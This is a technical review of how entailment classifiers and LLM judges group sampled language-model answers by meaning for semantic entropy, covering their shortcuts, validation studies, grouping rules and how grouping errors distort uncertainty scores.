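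*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) introduced a test of whether such words distract a model. It adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. This puts "not" in the hypothesis without changing the correct label, because the addition is true whatever the premise says. A companion test adds "and true is true", which lowers the word overlap between premise and hypothesis without adding a negation. The additions sound odd, but when people checked the second test, they still agreed with the original label 91% of the time. A tautology gives an accurate classifier no reason to change its label, as an added fact such as Shakespeare's birthplace might, so a change is a sign that the wording distracted the model.

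The same set of stress tests includes one for numerical reasoning. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), a later version for newer networks, gives the example of a premise in which Adam spent 1/6 of his lifetime in adolescence and a hypothesis in which he spent less than 1/6. Adding the words "less than" makes the hypothesis contradict the premise. Sampled answers with different meanings may differ by only a single digit. Numbers and dates can also be written differently and mean the same thing, so an entailment model could mistake different answers for equivalent ones or equivalent answers for different ones.

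The best evidence on how entailment models handle names is indirect. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all nouns, including proper names, from MultiNLI's test sentences. A RoBERTa model trained on the intact data labelled about 73% of the pairs correctly, down from 87.8% before the deletion. Without their nouns, "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome" would be identical. A model can therefore score well on MultiNLI without comparing names carefully, so a high score is poor evidence that it can tell one name from another. The experiment doesn't show that RoBERTa ignores names when they are present.

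The table applies these shortcuts to some invented answers. Its last column contains predictions and not measurements.

| Two answers to the same question | Same answer? | Surface feature | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1959" and "1969" | No | One digit differs after a shared prefix | False merge |
| "12 May 1937" and "5/12/37" | Yes | Different notation | False split |
| "He never married" and "He stayed single" | Yes | Negation in one answer | False split |
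| "Anne hired Mary" and "Mary hired Anne" | No | Same words in a different order | False merge |

### Rewording and unfamiliar forms

Above all, a method for grouping answers should tolerate changes in wording. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) measured how well entailment models do this. They took pairs that a model had labelled correctly and had a language model write five paraphrases of each hypothesis. They kept a paraphrase only if the entailment model itself judged that it and the original entailed each other. Two annotators checked 100 of the paraphrases and accepted 99%. The researchers then replaced the original hypothesis with each paraphrase and checked whether the model's label changed.

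Across six models trained on MultiNLI, at least one of the five paraphrases changed the model's label for an average of 12.9% of MultiNLI pairs and 23.7% of pairs from other sources. For DeBERTa-large, the model usually used for grouping, the figures were 11.5% on MultiNLI, 13.4% on SNLI and 38% to 45% on ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset. The ANLI figures are hard to interpret because DeBERTa-large labelled only 33% to 50% of those pairs correctly before paraphrasing, and when a model is close to guessing, its correct answers are partly luck and change easily.

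These figures count a pair if any of five paraphrases changes its label, so the rate per paraphrase could be as low as a fifth of the reported figure. For DeBERTa-large on MultiNLI, that means between 2.3% and 11.5%. However, the screening removed every paraphrase that the model did not classify as equivalent to the original. When a method groups answers, those paraphrases are wrongly put in separate groups, so the experiment misses some of the sensitivity that matters most.

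The results also matter for the algorithm because it compares each new answer with only one member of a group. If a premise entails a hypothesis, and the hypothesis and its paraphrase entail each other, then the premise must also entail the paraphrase. For 13.4% of the MultiNLI pairs labeled entailment, the models' labels broke this rule for at least one paraphrase. Because the models' judgments are not transitive, whether an answer joins a group can depend on which answer came first. For most of these pairs, the label changed only to neutral, and a paraphrase changed it to contradiction for just 2.8%. The non-defeating rule would therefore avoid many of the splits that the strict rule makes.

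Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, give three examples of answers that DeBERTa-large failed to match. In one, the model did not classify "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body" as entailing each other, which looks like a plain error. Another pair is less clear, because one answer mentions that mammals have "hair or fur" and the other mentions only hair and adds humans and dogs as examples. A careful reader could deny entailment in one direction. The examples show that the model can treat answers with the same meaning as different because of their wording, but three chosen pairs can't show how often this happens.

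Fragments are a more drastic change of form. MultiNLI consists mostly of full sentences, so a classifier with little practice on a question followed by one word might fall back on neutral and separate "Paris" from "The capital of France is Paris". The artifacts in SNLI suggest the opposite, since about half of its hypotheses with five words or fewer are entailments. Hoche and colleagues used entailment models to compare a model's correct full-sentence sampled answers with the bare reference answers, and found an average similarity of only 0.27. This supports the prediction that entailment models wrongly separate such answers, although an average similarity is not an error rate.

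### Do large language models share the shortcuts?

Some methods replace the small classifier with a prompted language model, which has not necessarily had any training on MultiNLI as a task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight such models from 2024 to 2026. To compare models with different starting accuracy, they computed how much of the performance above chance remained after deleting words:

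$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the scores before and after the deletion and $c$ is the chance score. They ran the test on MultiNLI and on ANLI. The latter comes from *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for which annotators wrote hypotheses intended to fool strong models. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | R without nouns | ANLI accuracy | R without nouns |
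|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every model that answered directly kept much more of its performance on MultiNLI than on ANLI. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had similar figures for both, but the researchers tested it on just 400 items per task.

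MultiNLI may have been in the language models' training data, so memorization could explain the result. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. In one set the hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions, and in another they avoided the best-known cues. When the nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When everything except nouns and verbs was deleted, including words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept less of their performance on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. This is strong evidence that the models can use the same cues as the older classifiers. Most of the new pairs had only one annotator, but the pattern doesn't depend on a few labels.

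A model that uses a cue when other information is missing doesn't necessarily need it. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact pairs without cues, so they can evidently draw the inference. This makes an LLM judge less likely than a small classifier to merge "Paris" and "Rome".

Language models are also still sensitive to wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested them on yes/no questions about what follows from statements of probability. Rewriting the premises of one problem, about conjunctivitis, changed accuracy by 12.8 points on average and by as much as 96. Most of the models also tended to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. If a model were judging whether answers mean the same thing, a bias towards "yes" would cause it to group answers with different meanings, and a bias towards "no" would cause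 it to separate answers with the same meaning.

### Debiasing and harder data

The simplest remedy is to add training examples in which a shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of MultiNLI's size. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed (from 84.1% to 84.4%). Deleting the easy examples is less promising. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral sentences, so it becomes a new cue for those labels.

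Another approach, called product of experts, changes the training and leaves the data alone. A deliberately limited helper model learns only the shortcut, and during training its probabilities are multiplied with those of the main model:

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y)\, p_{\text{helper}}(y).$$

The main model has little to learn from examples that the helper gets right with confidence, so it learns mostly from the others. The helper therefore determines which shortcuts the method can remove. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the helper receives only the hypothesis, so it can't learn about overlap with the premise. Ravuru and Srivastava gave their helper the surface patterns they had found, including overlap. Their best variant raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. With the plain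 version of the method, RoBERTa still scored only 27% to 32% on the three parts of ANLI, which is no better than chance, so removing known shortcuts did not make it a better judge of entailment in general.

HANS scores also depend on how long a model is trained. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that training BERT for more than ten passes through the data, rather than the three used in earlier studies, significantly improves its HANS scores. Some of the failures from 2019 may therefore be due to short training as well as the training data.

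Training on harder data helps more with ANLI. In tests by Arakelyan and colleagues, RoBERTa-large trained only on MultiNLI averaged about 33% accuracy across ANLI's three parts. A version trained on ANLI and three other datasets averages 56.1%. The version of DeBERTa-large that most uncertainty methods use has had no such training and averages about 39%.

Training on HANS-like examples or ANLI might not fix the grouping of sampled answers. Both consist mainly of full sentences, so they give a model little training on fragments. Examples that discourage reliance on overlap should reduce false merges, but they can also make a model reject valid entailments. When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on most of their new examples but left out the passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, it misclassified every sentence of that kind in the test. Such a model would decide that "The judge was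 paid by the actor" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", so two answers with those wordings would end up in separate groups.

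## How often do entailment models group answers as people would?

Measuring how often an entailment model groups answers wrongly requires people to judge real sampled answers, and few researchers have arranged this. In one test, the model was right about 95% of the time, while in another it gave pairs of correct answers an average entailment probability below 0.3. These results can both be accurate because the researchers chose very different pairs and scored them differently. Entailment models mostly agree with people about short answers in the same form, but they often fail when one answer is much longer than the other.

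### The original validation

Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier by hand when they introduced the method. They took 300 samples each from TriviaQA and CoQA, all generated by the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, and labelled whether the answers meant the same thing. DeBERTa's classifications matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. For CoQA, the main text gives 95.5% and the appendix gives 95.3%. The appendix figure is probably right, because 286 out of 300 is 95.3% and no whole number out of 300 gives 95.5%. With so few labels, each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so the difference between the datasets could be due to chance.

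Accuracy also depends on how many of the pairs really share a meaning. If $\pi$ is the share that do, $r$ is the share of those that the classifier joins, and $s$ is the share of the other pairs that it keeps apart, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi r + (1-\pi)s.$$

Suppose 90% of pairs share a meaning. A classifier that correctly judges 95% of matching pairs and 95% of differing pairs has an accuracy of 95%. So does one that joins every matching pair but also joins half of the differing pairs. If only half the pairs shared a meaning, the first classifier would still score 95%, but the second would score 75%. Kuhn and colleagues report neither $r$ nor $s$.

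The reported group counts give a rough estimate of $\pi$. The largest OPT model answered 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly. Weighting the earlier averages for right and wrong answers by this accuracy gives 1.36 groups per question, so between 80% and 96% of all pairs must be in the same group, depending on group sizes. On TriviaQA, where the model was right 50.6% of the time, the average is 2.88 groups and the range is 29% to 79%. A rule that joined every pair would therefore score at least 80% on random pairs from CoQA and at most 79% on random pairs from TriviaQA. These ranges rely on the classifier's groups and on a larger OPT model than the one in the validation, but they suggest that 92.7% on TriviaQA is more impressive than the CoQA result.

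Repeated answers make the task even easier. The prompt for TriviaQA included ten worked examples with short answers for the model to copy, such as "The Full Monty" and "Crawford". Many samples of a well-known answer were probably identical, and a classifier should rarely fail to match a text with itself. If half of the 300 samples were identical pairs and the classifier got all of those right, its error rate on the rest would be 14.7%, compared with 7.3% overall. Kuhn and colleagues don't say how many pairs were identical.

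The classifier did much worse on badly formed answers. The sampling temperature controls how often a language model picks unlikely tokens, and semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage the model had to consult. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 100 of the classifier's judgments at this temperature and found only 61% correct. At such high temperatures, length-normalised entropy without any grouping did better than semantic entropy on CoQA.

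It is unclear what it means for two nonsensical answers to agree, so some of the 39% may reflect doubtful labels rather than a poor classifier. Later experiments have mostly avoided such text. For example, Farquhar and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1 but restrict the model to the 50 most likely tokens, and exclude the least likely tokens that together make up a tenth of the probability.

### GPT models and human raters

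Farquhar and colleagues describe their comparison of DeBERTa and prompted language models in words. They report that GPT-3.5's predictions "agree well with human raters", and they loosened the rule for biographies because DeBERTa had "slightly lower recall". Lower recall ($r$ in the formula above) means more false splits, but we can't tell from this whether DeBERTa also made more false merges.

They chose DeBERTa for the biographies despite this weakness, which shows that the model that agrees best with human judgment can differ from the one that is most useful for detecting errors.

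### Comparing whole groupings

McCabe and colleagues compared complete groupings of answers with a person's. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with several correct answers, like "Name a continent on Earth". A person then removed duplicates and questions with only one possible answer, which left 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one annotator sorted the 13,100 answers by meaning.

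They used three measures to compare an automatic grouping with the annotator's. Two of these count pairs of answers. Let $TP$ be the number of pairs that both groupings put together and $TN$ the number that both keep apart. $FP$ counts the pairs that only the method joins, which are false merges, and $FN$ counts the pairs that only the annotator joins, which are false splits. Pairwise agreement (PA) is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree, and the Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI) leaves out the pairs that both keep apart:

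$$PA = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}, \qquad FMI = \frac{TP}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)}}.$$

The third measure, normalised mutual information (NMI), asks how much an answer's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other:

$$NMI = \frac{2\,I(A;B)}{H(A)+H(B)},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two groupings, $I$ is their mutual information and $H$ is the entropy of the group sizes. All three measures equal 1 when the groupings are the same.

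These metrics can give very different scores to the same bad grouping. Suppose the annotator divides 100 answers into groups of 90 and 10, and a method puts all 100 together. The method has missed the only difference in meaning, but it still scores 0.82 on PA and 0.90 on FMI, while its NMI is zero.

McCabe and colleagues tested an entailment model and several ways of clustering sentence embeddings. They also tested GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, using the prompt from Farquhar and colleagues. Of the clustering methods, DBSCAN joins answers whose vectors lie close together in dense regions, using a radius that the user sets, and HDBSCAN adapts to regions of different density. The table gives the averages for questions on which the annotator saw more than one meaning.

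| Method | FMI | NMI | PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, without the question | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| LLM judge | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

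By the two pair-based measures, the entailment model is about as good as the LLM judge, and McCabe and colleagues chose it for the rest of their work because it costs less. Its NMI is less favourable. The low NMI of the embedding method with a radius of 0.15 suggests that it grouped nearly all the answers together, yet it still reached an FMI of 0.79. The entailment model's FMI of 0.84 is therefore not far above what a method could get by making few distinctions.

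The entailment model probably scored lower on NMI because it handled the less common answers worse. A group of 90 answers contains 4,005 pairs and a group of ten contains only 45, so the common answers dominate any measure that counts pairs. NMI gives the smaller groups more weight. These groups matter for uncertainty estimation because a less common answer may be the only sign that the model generating the answers is unsure.

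McCabe and colleagues also scored the questions on which the annotator saw only one meaning. PA was 0.89 for the entailment model and 0.80 for the LLM judge, which would mean that the judge made more false splits. But something seems wrong with these results. A wider radius should make DBSCAN join more answers, which should bring the grouping closer to the annotator's when all the answers mean the same thing. Instead, the printed NMI falls from 0.65 to 0.25 as the radius grows. The column may include questions with several meanings, or the stray answers that DBSCAN leaves ungrouped may distort it. Either way, these results are weak evidence that entailment models are better than LLM judges when all the answers agree.

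The test also differs from the usual method by using a classifier based on DeBERTaV3, a newer model than the usual DeBERTa-large, and by comparing answers without putting the question before each one. Leaving out the question could prevent some false merges but also makes fragments harder to match, so the 0.85 could be too high or too low for the standard procedure. Only one person annotated the answers, so we can't tell how closely a second person would have agreed.

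### Pairs chosen to be difficult

Hoche and colleagues looked for pairs on which entailment models might fail, rather than a representative sample. Each of their two tests has 1,000 pairs of correct answers to questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches. For the first, a language model answered each question 20 times, an LLM judge marked the answers against a reference, and the researchers paired the shortest correct answer with the longest. In their example, the short answer is "Charles Darwin." and the long one is a sentence saying that he wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The average entailment probability for this test, over both directions, was 0.29. The second test, mentioned earlier, compares full sentences with bare reference answers, and its average was 0.27.

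These averages limit how many of the pairs a method could join. If a method joins two answers only when the probability of entailment is above 0.5 in both directions, every pair it joins has an average above 0.5, so it can join at most 58% of the pairs in the first test and 53% in the second. If all the pairs share a meaning, at least 42% and 47% of them are false splits. The true shares of false splits are probably much higher. If the classifier gave nearly all the probability to one label every time, the method could join at most about 29% of the first set and 27% of the second. Using the most probable of the three labels, as the original method does, could in principle join more pairs, because entailment can be the most probable label with a probability just over one third.

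The strict rule itself causes some of these splits, since it separates answers that differ only in added remarks. The short answer about Darwin omits 1859, so even a perfect entailment model would give the pair an average of 0.5. When a longer answer adds words but no facts, as in "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", a perfect model would give an average of 1.

Hoche and colleagues attribute the low score to extra detail, which blocks entailment in one direction. If that were the whole explanation, the score would be at least 0.5. But the averages for the two directions add up to only 0.58, so even the easier direction, from the long answer to the short one, can't average more than 0.58. The classifier must often have failed to detect that a sentence naming Darwin entails the answer "Charles Darwin," which is an error by any definition if the judge was right to mark both answers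 correct.

The low score in the second test may be partly due to a missing question. According to the appendix, the question is attached to each answer in the comparison, but the formula includes it only with the premise. If the tests followed the formula, the classifier had to determine whether a sentence entails the single word "Paris", which may have made the task harder.

These tests can detect only false splits, so a classifier that joined every pair of answers would get a perfect score on both.

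### Why 95% and 0.29 are compatible

Twenty correct answers to one question form 190 pairs, and the length test uses only the pair with the greatest difference in length. An entailment model can fail on most such pairs and still do well on an ordinary sample. Suppose 5% of matching pairs differ this much in length, and the model groups together 20% of those and 98% of the rest. It would group together 94% of all matching pairs, which is close to the accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues found.

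How often such pairs occur depends largely on the prompt. The examples in the TriviaQA prompt encouraged OPT to give bare names. Farquhar and colleagues asked for a single brief but complete sentence, which leaves more room for variation but discourages fragments. Hoche and colleagues, in their own uncertainty experiments, only told the models to answer the question, to keep the natural variety in wording and length. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the answering model and prompt as well as the classifier. Someone who applies the 95% figure to a chatbot that sometimes replies with a name and sometimes with a paragraph will probably underestimate the number of false splits.

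A model that is highly accurate on pairs can also make frequent mistakes in whole groupings. If ten answers share a meaning, the clustering algorithm needs nine correct comparisons to put them all in one group. If errors are independent, it would succeed about half the time with 92.7% accuracy on each comparison, and 65% of the time with 95.3%. If all ten answers differ, the algorithm makes 45 comparisons, and the chance of getting them all right is about 3% at the lower accuracy and 11% at the higher.

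Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If the first answer is oddly worded, the classifier may wrongly judge that all nine others differ from it in meaning, while ten identical answers should be grouped correctly. Errors therefore tend to concentrate in certain questions, and the share of questions with a perfect grouping is probably higher than these calculations suggest. Still, a 7% error rate on pairs doesn't mean that 93% of questions have the right groups.

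Pairwise agreement also depends on the number of answers. If a model wrongly separates one answer from $n-1$ others with the same meaning, it gets $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs wrong, or $2/n$ of them. One such mistake lowers agreement by 20 percentage points with ten answers, but by only 2 with 100. The 0.85 that McCabe and colleagues report, with 100 answers per question, is therefore hard to compare with results for the usual ten. If all 100 answers meant the same thing, splitting them into groups of 92 and 8 would give a score of about 0.85.

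### Specialist text and other languages

All of these tests use mostly general questions, and specialist answers could be harder to group. Two medical answers may use different names for the same drug, such as "oxytocin" and the brand name "Syntocinon". Others may differ by one letter and mean different things, like the KRAS G12C and G12D mutations in the example from Farquhar and colleagues. Training on telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction gives a classifier little exposure to such terms, so it could make false splits in the first case and false merges in the second. An annotator without medical training could make the same mistakes, so measuring accuracy on such text requires specialists.

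Researchers have nevertheless applied semantic entropy in medicine, where errors can be serious. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* uses questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. GPT-4o answered each question ten times, and the study compared how well semantic entropy and perplexity, a score based on token probabilities, detect inaccurate answers. But a detection score alone can't show how accurate the groups of answers are, because it also depends on whether GPT-4o's mistakes vary from one sample to the next.

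These experiments give no error rate for languages other than English. Kuhn, McCabe, Hoche and their colleagues all used English questions, and DeBERTa-large was trained for entailment on English sentence pairs. Other languages may pose problems that English tests don't reveal. In Finnish, for example, "Pariisi" means "Paris" and "Pariisissa" means "in Paris", so two samples could name the same place with different word forms.

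A team working in another language or a specialist field could repeat the original check on its own data, since the check took only 300 labels per dataset. The team would learn more if it left out identical answers and reported error rates separately for matching and differing pairs.

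## How do grouping errors change an uncertainty score?

How much a grouping error changes the uncertainty score depends on which answers it affects and how many share their group. A single false split can add a third of a nat to one question's score and much less to another's. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural, as it is throughout.) An error rate for pairs of answers therefore does not show how much the final score will change.

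### The arithmetic of one error

Suppose a group has probability $p$, and the classifier wrongly breaks it into parts that hold shares $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ of that probability. The group used to contribute $-p\ln p$ to the entropy. Its parts contribute

$$-\sum_j p q_j \ln (p q_j) = -p\ln p + p\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big),$$

so the entropy rises by $p$ times the entropy of the split. Take two groups with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which give a score of 0.673. If the larger one breaks into halves, the score rises by $0.6 \times \ln 2 = 0.416$, to 1.089. A false merge reverses the arithmetic. Joining the groups of 0.6 and 0.4 removes the whole 0.673 and leaves a score of zero, which is what a model that always gave the same answer would get.

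The table applies this to discrete semantic entropy with ten answers. The sizes 7, 2 and 1 come from the earlier example, where seven answers named Paris, two named Lyon and one named Marseille.

| Correct group sizes | Error | Sizes after the error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One answer splits off | 9, 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | Two answers split off separately | 8, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
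| 7, 2, 1 | The two Lyon answers separate | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 7, 2, 1 | Marseille joins Paris | 8, 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 7, 2, 1 | Lyon joins Paris | 9, 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Separating one answer from nine others raises the score more than twice as much as separating two Lyon answers from each other. False splits therefore change the score most when the model's answers agree, and have no effect when all ten answers already differ. False merges change it most when they join large groups. Nobody can find these errors from the score alone, because nine matching answers and a falsely separated tenth get 0.33 (first row), the same score as nine matching answers and one that really disagrees.

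Using token probabilities in the score can reduce the effect of a false split. If the separated answer has only 1% of the total probability, the split adds 0.06 to the score instead of 0.33. McCabe and colleagues found that scores with and without token probabilities were nearly the same on average, but that token probabilities helped when a sample happened to contain too many rare answers.

### How small errors add up

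Suppose the classifier fails to match two answers with the same meaning 7% of the time, close to the overall error rate that Kuhn and colleagues measured on TriviaQA. Ten answers that agree form a single group only if all nine comparisons with the first succeed. If the comparisons fail independently, the chance of more than one group is

$$1 - 0.93^9 = 0.48.$$

The average score for such a question is then about 0.18 instead of zero. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the chance of getting more than one group rises to 75% with twenty answers, and the score approaches 0.27 as the sample grows.

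Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the wording, and answers to the same question tend to share a style. Suppose half the questions get identical short answers, which never cause a false split, and the other half get wordier answers that fail to match 14% of the time. The average failure rate is still 7%, but now 74% of the questions in the wordier half have more than one group, or 37% of all questions.

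In an extreme case, all nine comparisons fail together on 7% of questions and never fail on the rest. They could all fail if the first answer is oddly worded. The other nine answers might still match one another and form their own group, giving a score of 0.33, the same as if a single later answer had split off.

### Labels that don't fit together

Liang and colleagues point out that methods that group answers need a relation that is symmetric and transitive. Requiring entailment in both directions guarantees symmetry, because the order of the two answers doesn't matter. This is useful because the classifiers are often inconsistent. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) reports that when a BERT model labelled a pair a contradiction, it had about a 60% chance of giving an inconsistent label when the two sentences were swapped.

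No such device guarantees transitivity. *A Logic-Driven Framework* found fewer violations of transitivity than of symmetry, but more training data did not reliably reduce the transitivity violations. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) found in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* that models did not consistently chain two inferences into a third. These experiments used older models, but the paraphrase tests described earlier found similar inconsistencies in newer ones.

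Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their classifier's judgments are not strictly transitive, so the groups might depend on the order of the comparisons. They say this caused no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs, but they don't report how often a different order changes the groups.

Suppose a model is asked which US president signed a law, and its ten sampled answers are "George W. Bush" five times, "George H. W. Bush" four times and "George Bush" once. If the classifier accepts the short name as equivalent to either full name but keeps the full names apart, the grouping depends on the rule for adding an answer to a group. Researchers have used at least three such rules.

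The original algorithm, which *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* still uses, compares a new answer with the first member of each group. Here the two presidents end up in the same group only if "George Bush" comes first, so that the other answers have to match it to join.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) let a text join a group if it matches any member. They used this rule to group millions of claims from language models and measure how varied those claims were. Under this rule, "George Bush" can connect the two presidents even when it does not come first. If only one of the full names has appeared before it, "George Bush" joins that name's group, and the other full name then joins by matching "George Bush".

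*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, merges all answers connected by any chain of matches. The grouping no longer depends on the order of the answers, but a single "George Bush" always joins the two presidents, and the uncertainty score is zero. *HEDGE* also adds a filter based on contradictions, which could prevent this if the classifier labels the full names as contradictory.

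The rules rank in the opposite order on false splits, because a rule that gives an answer more chances to match can still group it correctly after more failed comparisons. The table gives the chance of each error. The first column of figures assumes ten answers with the same meaning and comparisons that fail independently 7% of the time. The second averages over all orders of the Bush answers, without a contradiction filter, and assumes that an answer matching two groups joins the one it matches more closely.

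| Rule | Ten matching answers form more than one group | The two presidents share a group |
|---|---|---|
| Match the first member | 48% | 10% |
| Match any member | 7.5% | 27% |
| Merge all linked answers | Almost never | 100% |

The low figures for false splits depend heavily on errors being independent across comparisons. An answer with unusual wording may fail to match any other answer, and then no linking rule will group it with answers that share its meaning.

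Wright and colleagues' results suggest that both kinds of error occur in practice. They had to add a step to break up groups of more than 100 claims, yet an LLM judge still classified 13.8% of the ungrouped claims it checked as belonging in a nearby group. When they instead clustered sentence embeddings with settings that link chains of neighbouring claims, that share fell to 0.4%, but the judge's rating of the groups' coherence also fell, from 4.17 to 3.48 out of 5. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the linking rule, because the measure of similarity changed too.

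For short factual answers, adding an answer to a group when it matches the group's first member seems a reasonable default if false merges are the bigger concern. Users can check the result by shuffling the answers and grouping them again, which takes little computation if the classifier's labels for all pairs are already stored. If the score changes much, the labels are inconsistent for that question. Some later methods avoid choosing a grouping rule by using graded similarities instead of groups.

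### Errors that change the ranking

A wrong score doesn't necessarily make a method worse at detecting wrong answers. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the questions, so it would not change if false splits added 0.2 to every score. The area under the rejection accuracy curve, the other main measure in Farquhar and colleagues, also depends only on this ranking. This curve tracks the accuracy of the remaining answers as a system refuses more questions, starting with the most uncertain.

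A constant error rate across pairs of answers does some harm, since false splits raise low scores more than high ones and chance determines which questions they affect. Errors that depend on some feature of the questions do much more harm. Suppose half the questions get short answers, which the classifier groups perfectly. When the language model is right, all ten answers agree and the score is 0; when it is wrong, they divide 8 to 2 and the score is 0.50. The other half get long answers with the same pattern of agreement, but false splits divide the group of ten into seven and three, and the group of eight into five and three. The scores are then 0.61 for right answers and 1.03 for wrong ones.

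The AUROC is 1 within both the short answers and the long ones. For the whole set it is 0.75, because every correct long answer has a higher uncertainty score than every incorrect short one. Topic can have the same effect. If a classifier doesn't recognise that two names refer to the same drug, questions about medicine will look more uncertain than questions about geography. An AUROC measured on one dataset with one style of answer may not reveal this problem at all.

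Grouping errors may also depend on whether the answers are correct, which can help or hurt the score's ability to detect wrong answers. If correct answers tend to include more added detail, false splits raise scores that should be low. But if a model varies its wording more when it is incorrect, false splits raise scores that should be high and can improve the AUROC. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits of grouping by LLM judges that found about 94% accuracy on short factual questions, with most of the errors being false splits of wordy refusals to answer. Such splits make the model appear less confident. If the evaluation counts refusals as wrong answers, they would also make detection look better, even though the grouping is mistaken.

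False merges are hardest to recover from when they put every sampled answer in one group. For example, if a model's answers vary between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D and the classifier treats the two as the same drug target, the confabulation gets an uncertainty score of zero and ranks with the most certain answers.

The type of error matters for estimating entropy as well as for ranking. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) treats each comparison as a noisy yes or no and studies how accurately any method could recover the true entropy in the worst case. This limit changes when the judge's ability to recognise a match varies with the meaning, so a single average accuracy is not enough to describe a judge.

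Deployed systems often need a fixed threshold, and then even uniform errors matter. For example, a system might refuse to answer whenever discrete semantic entropy exceeds 0.3. With ten samples, any split gives an entropy of at least 0.33. Under the independent 7% failure rate, the system would refuse 48% of the questions on which all ten answers agree. Choosing the threshold on data grouped by the same classifier would help, but a new prompt that produces longer answers could make that threshold wrong again.

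### Rare meanings that never appear

False splits, which put answers with the same meaning in different groups, raise the score, while small samples lower it. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33. A sample of ten answers will miss the rarer one 35% of the time, and the score is then zero. Even with perfect grouping, discrete semantic entropy averages 0.27 over repeated samples of ten.

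The score falls further below the true entropy as the number of possible meanings grows. McCabe and colleagues consider a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely, and so on. They calculate that with more than four meanings, we should expect ten samples to miss at least one. With five meanings, the true entropy is 1.43 and the average score is 1.20.

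A test of this on real models compared scores from ten answers with semantic entropy from 100 answers to the same question. The ten-answer scores were too low on average. They were then corrected for meanings that did not appear in the ten answers, with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83 across five models.

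However, the reference value relied on the same entailment model, and McCabe and colleagues took its groups as given. Some of the "new" meanings in the larger samples may have been false splits, which also increase the score as the sample grows. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that false splits could bias the final score upward. The experiment is good evidence that ten samples give lower scores than 100, but it can't show how close either score is to the entropy over groups that a person would form.

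The two biases can partly cancel each other. This example applies the independent 7% failure rate to a unanimous question and to the question with five Zipf-distributed meanings. The last column is an approximation for the second question.

| Question | True entropy | Ten samples, perfect grouping | Ten samples with false splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Five meanings | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.29 |

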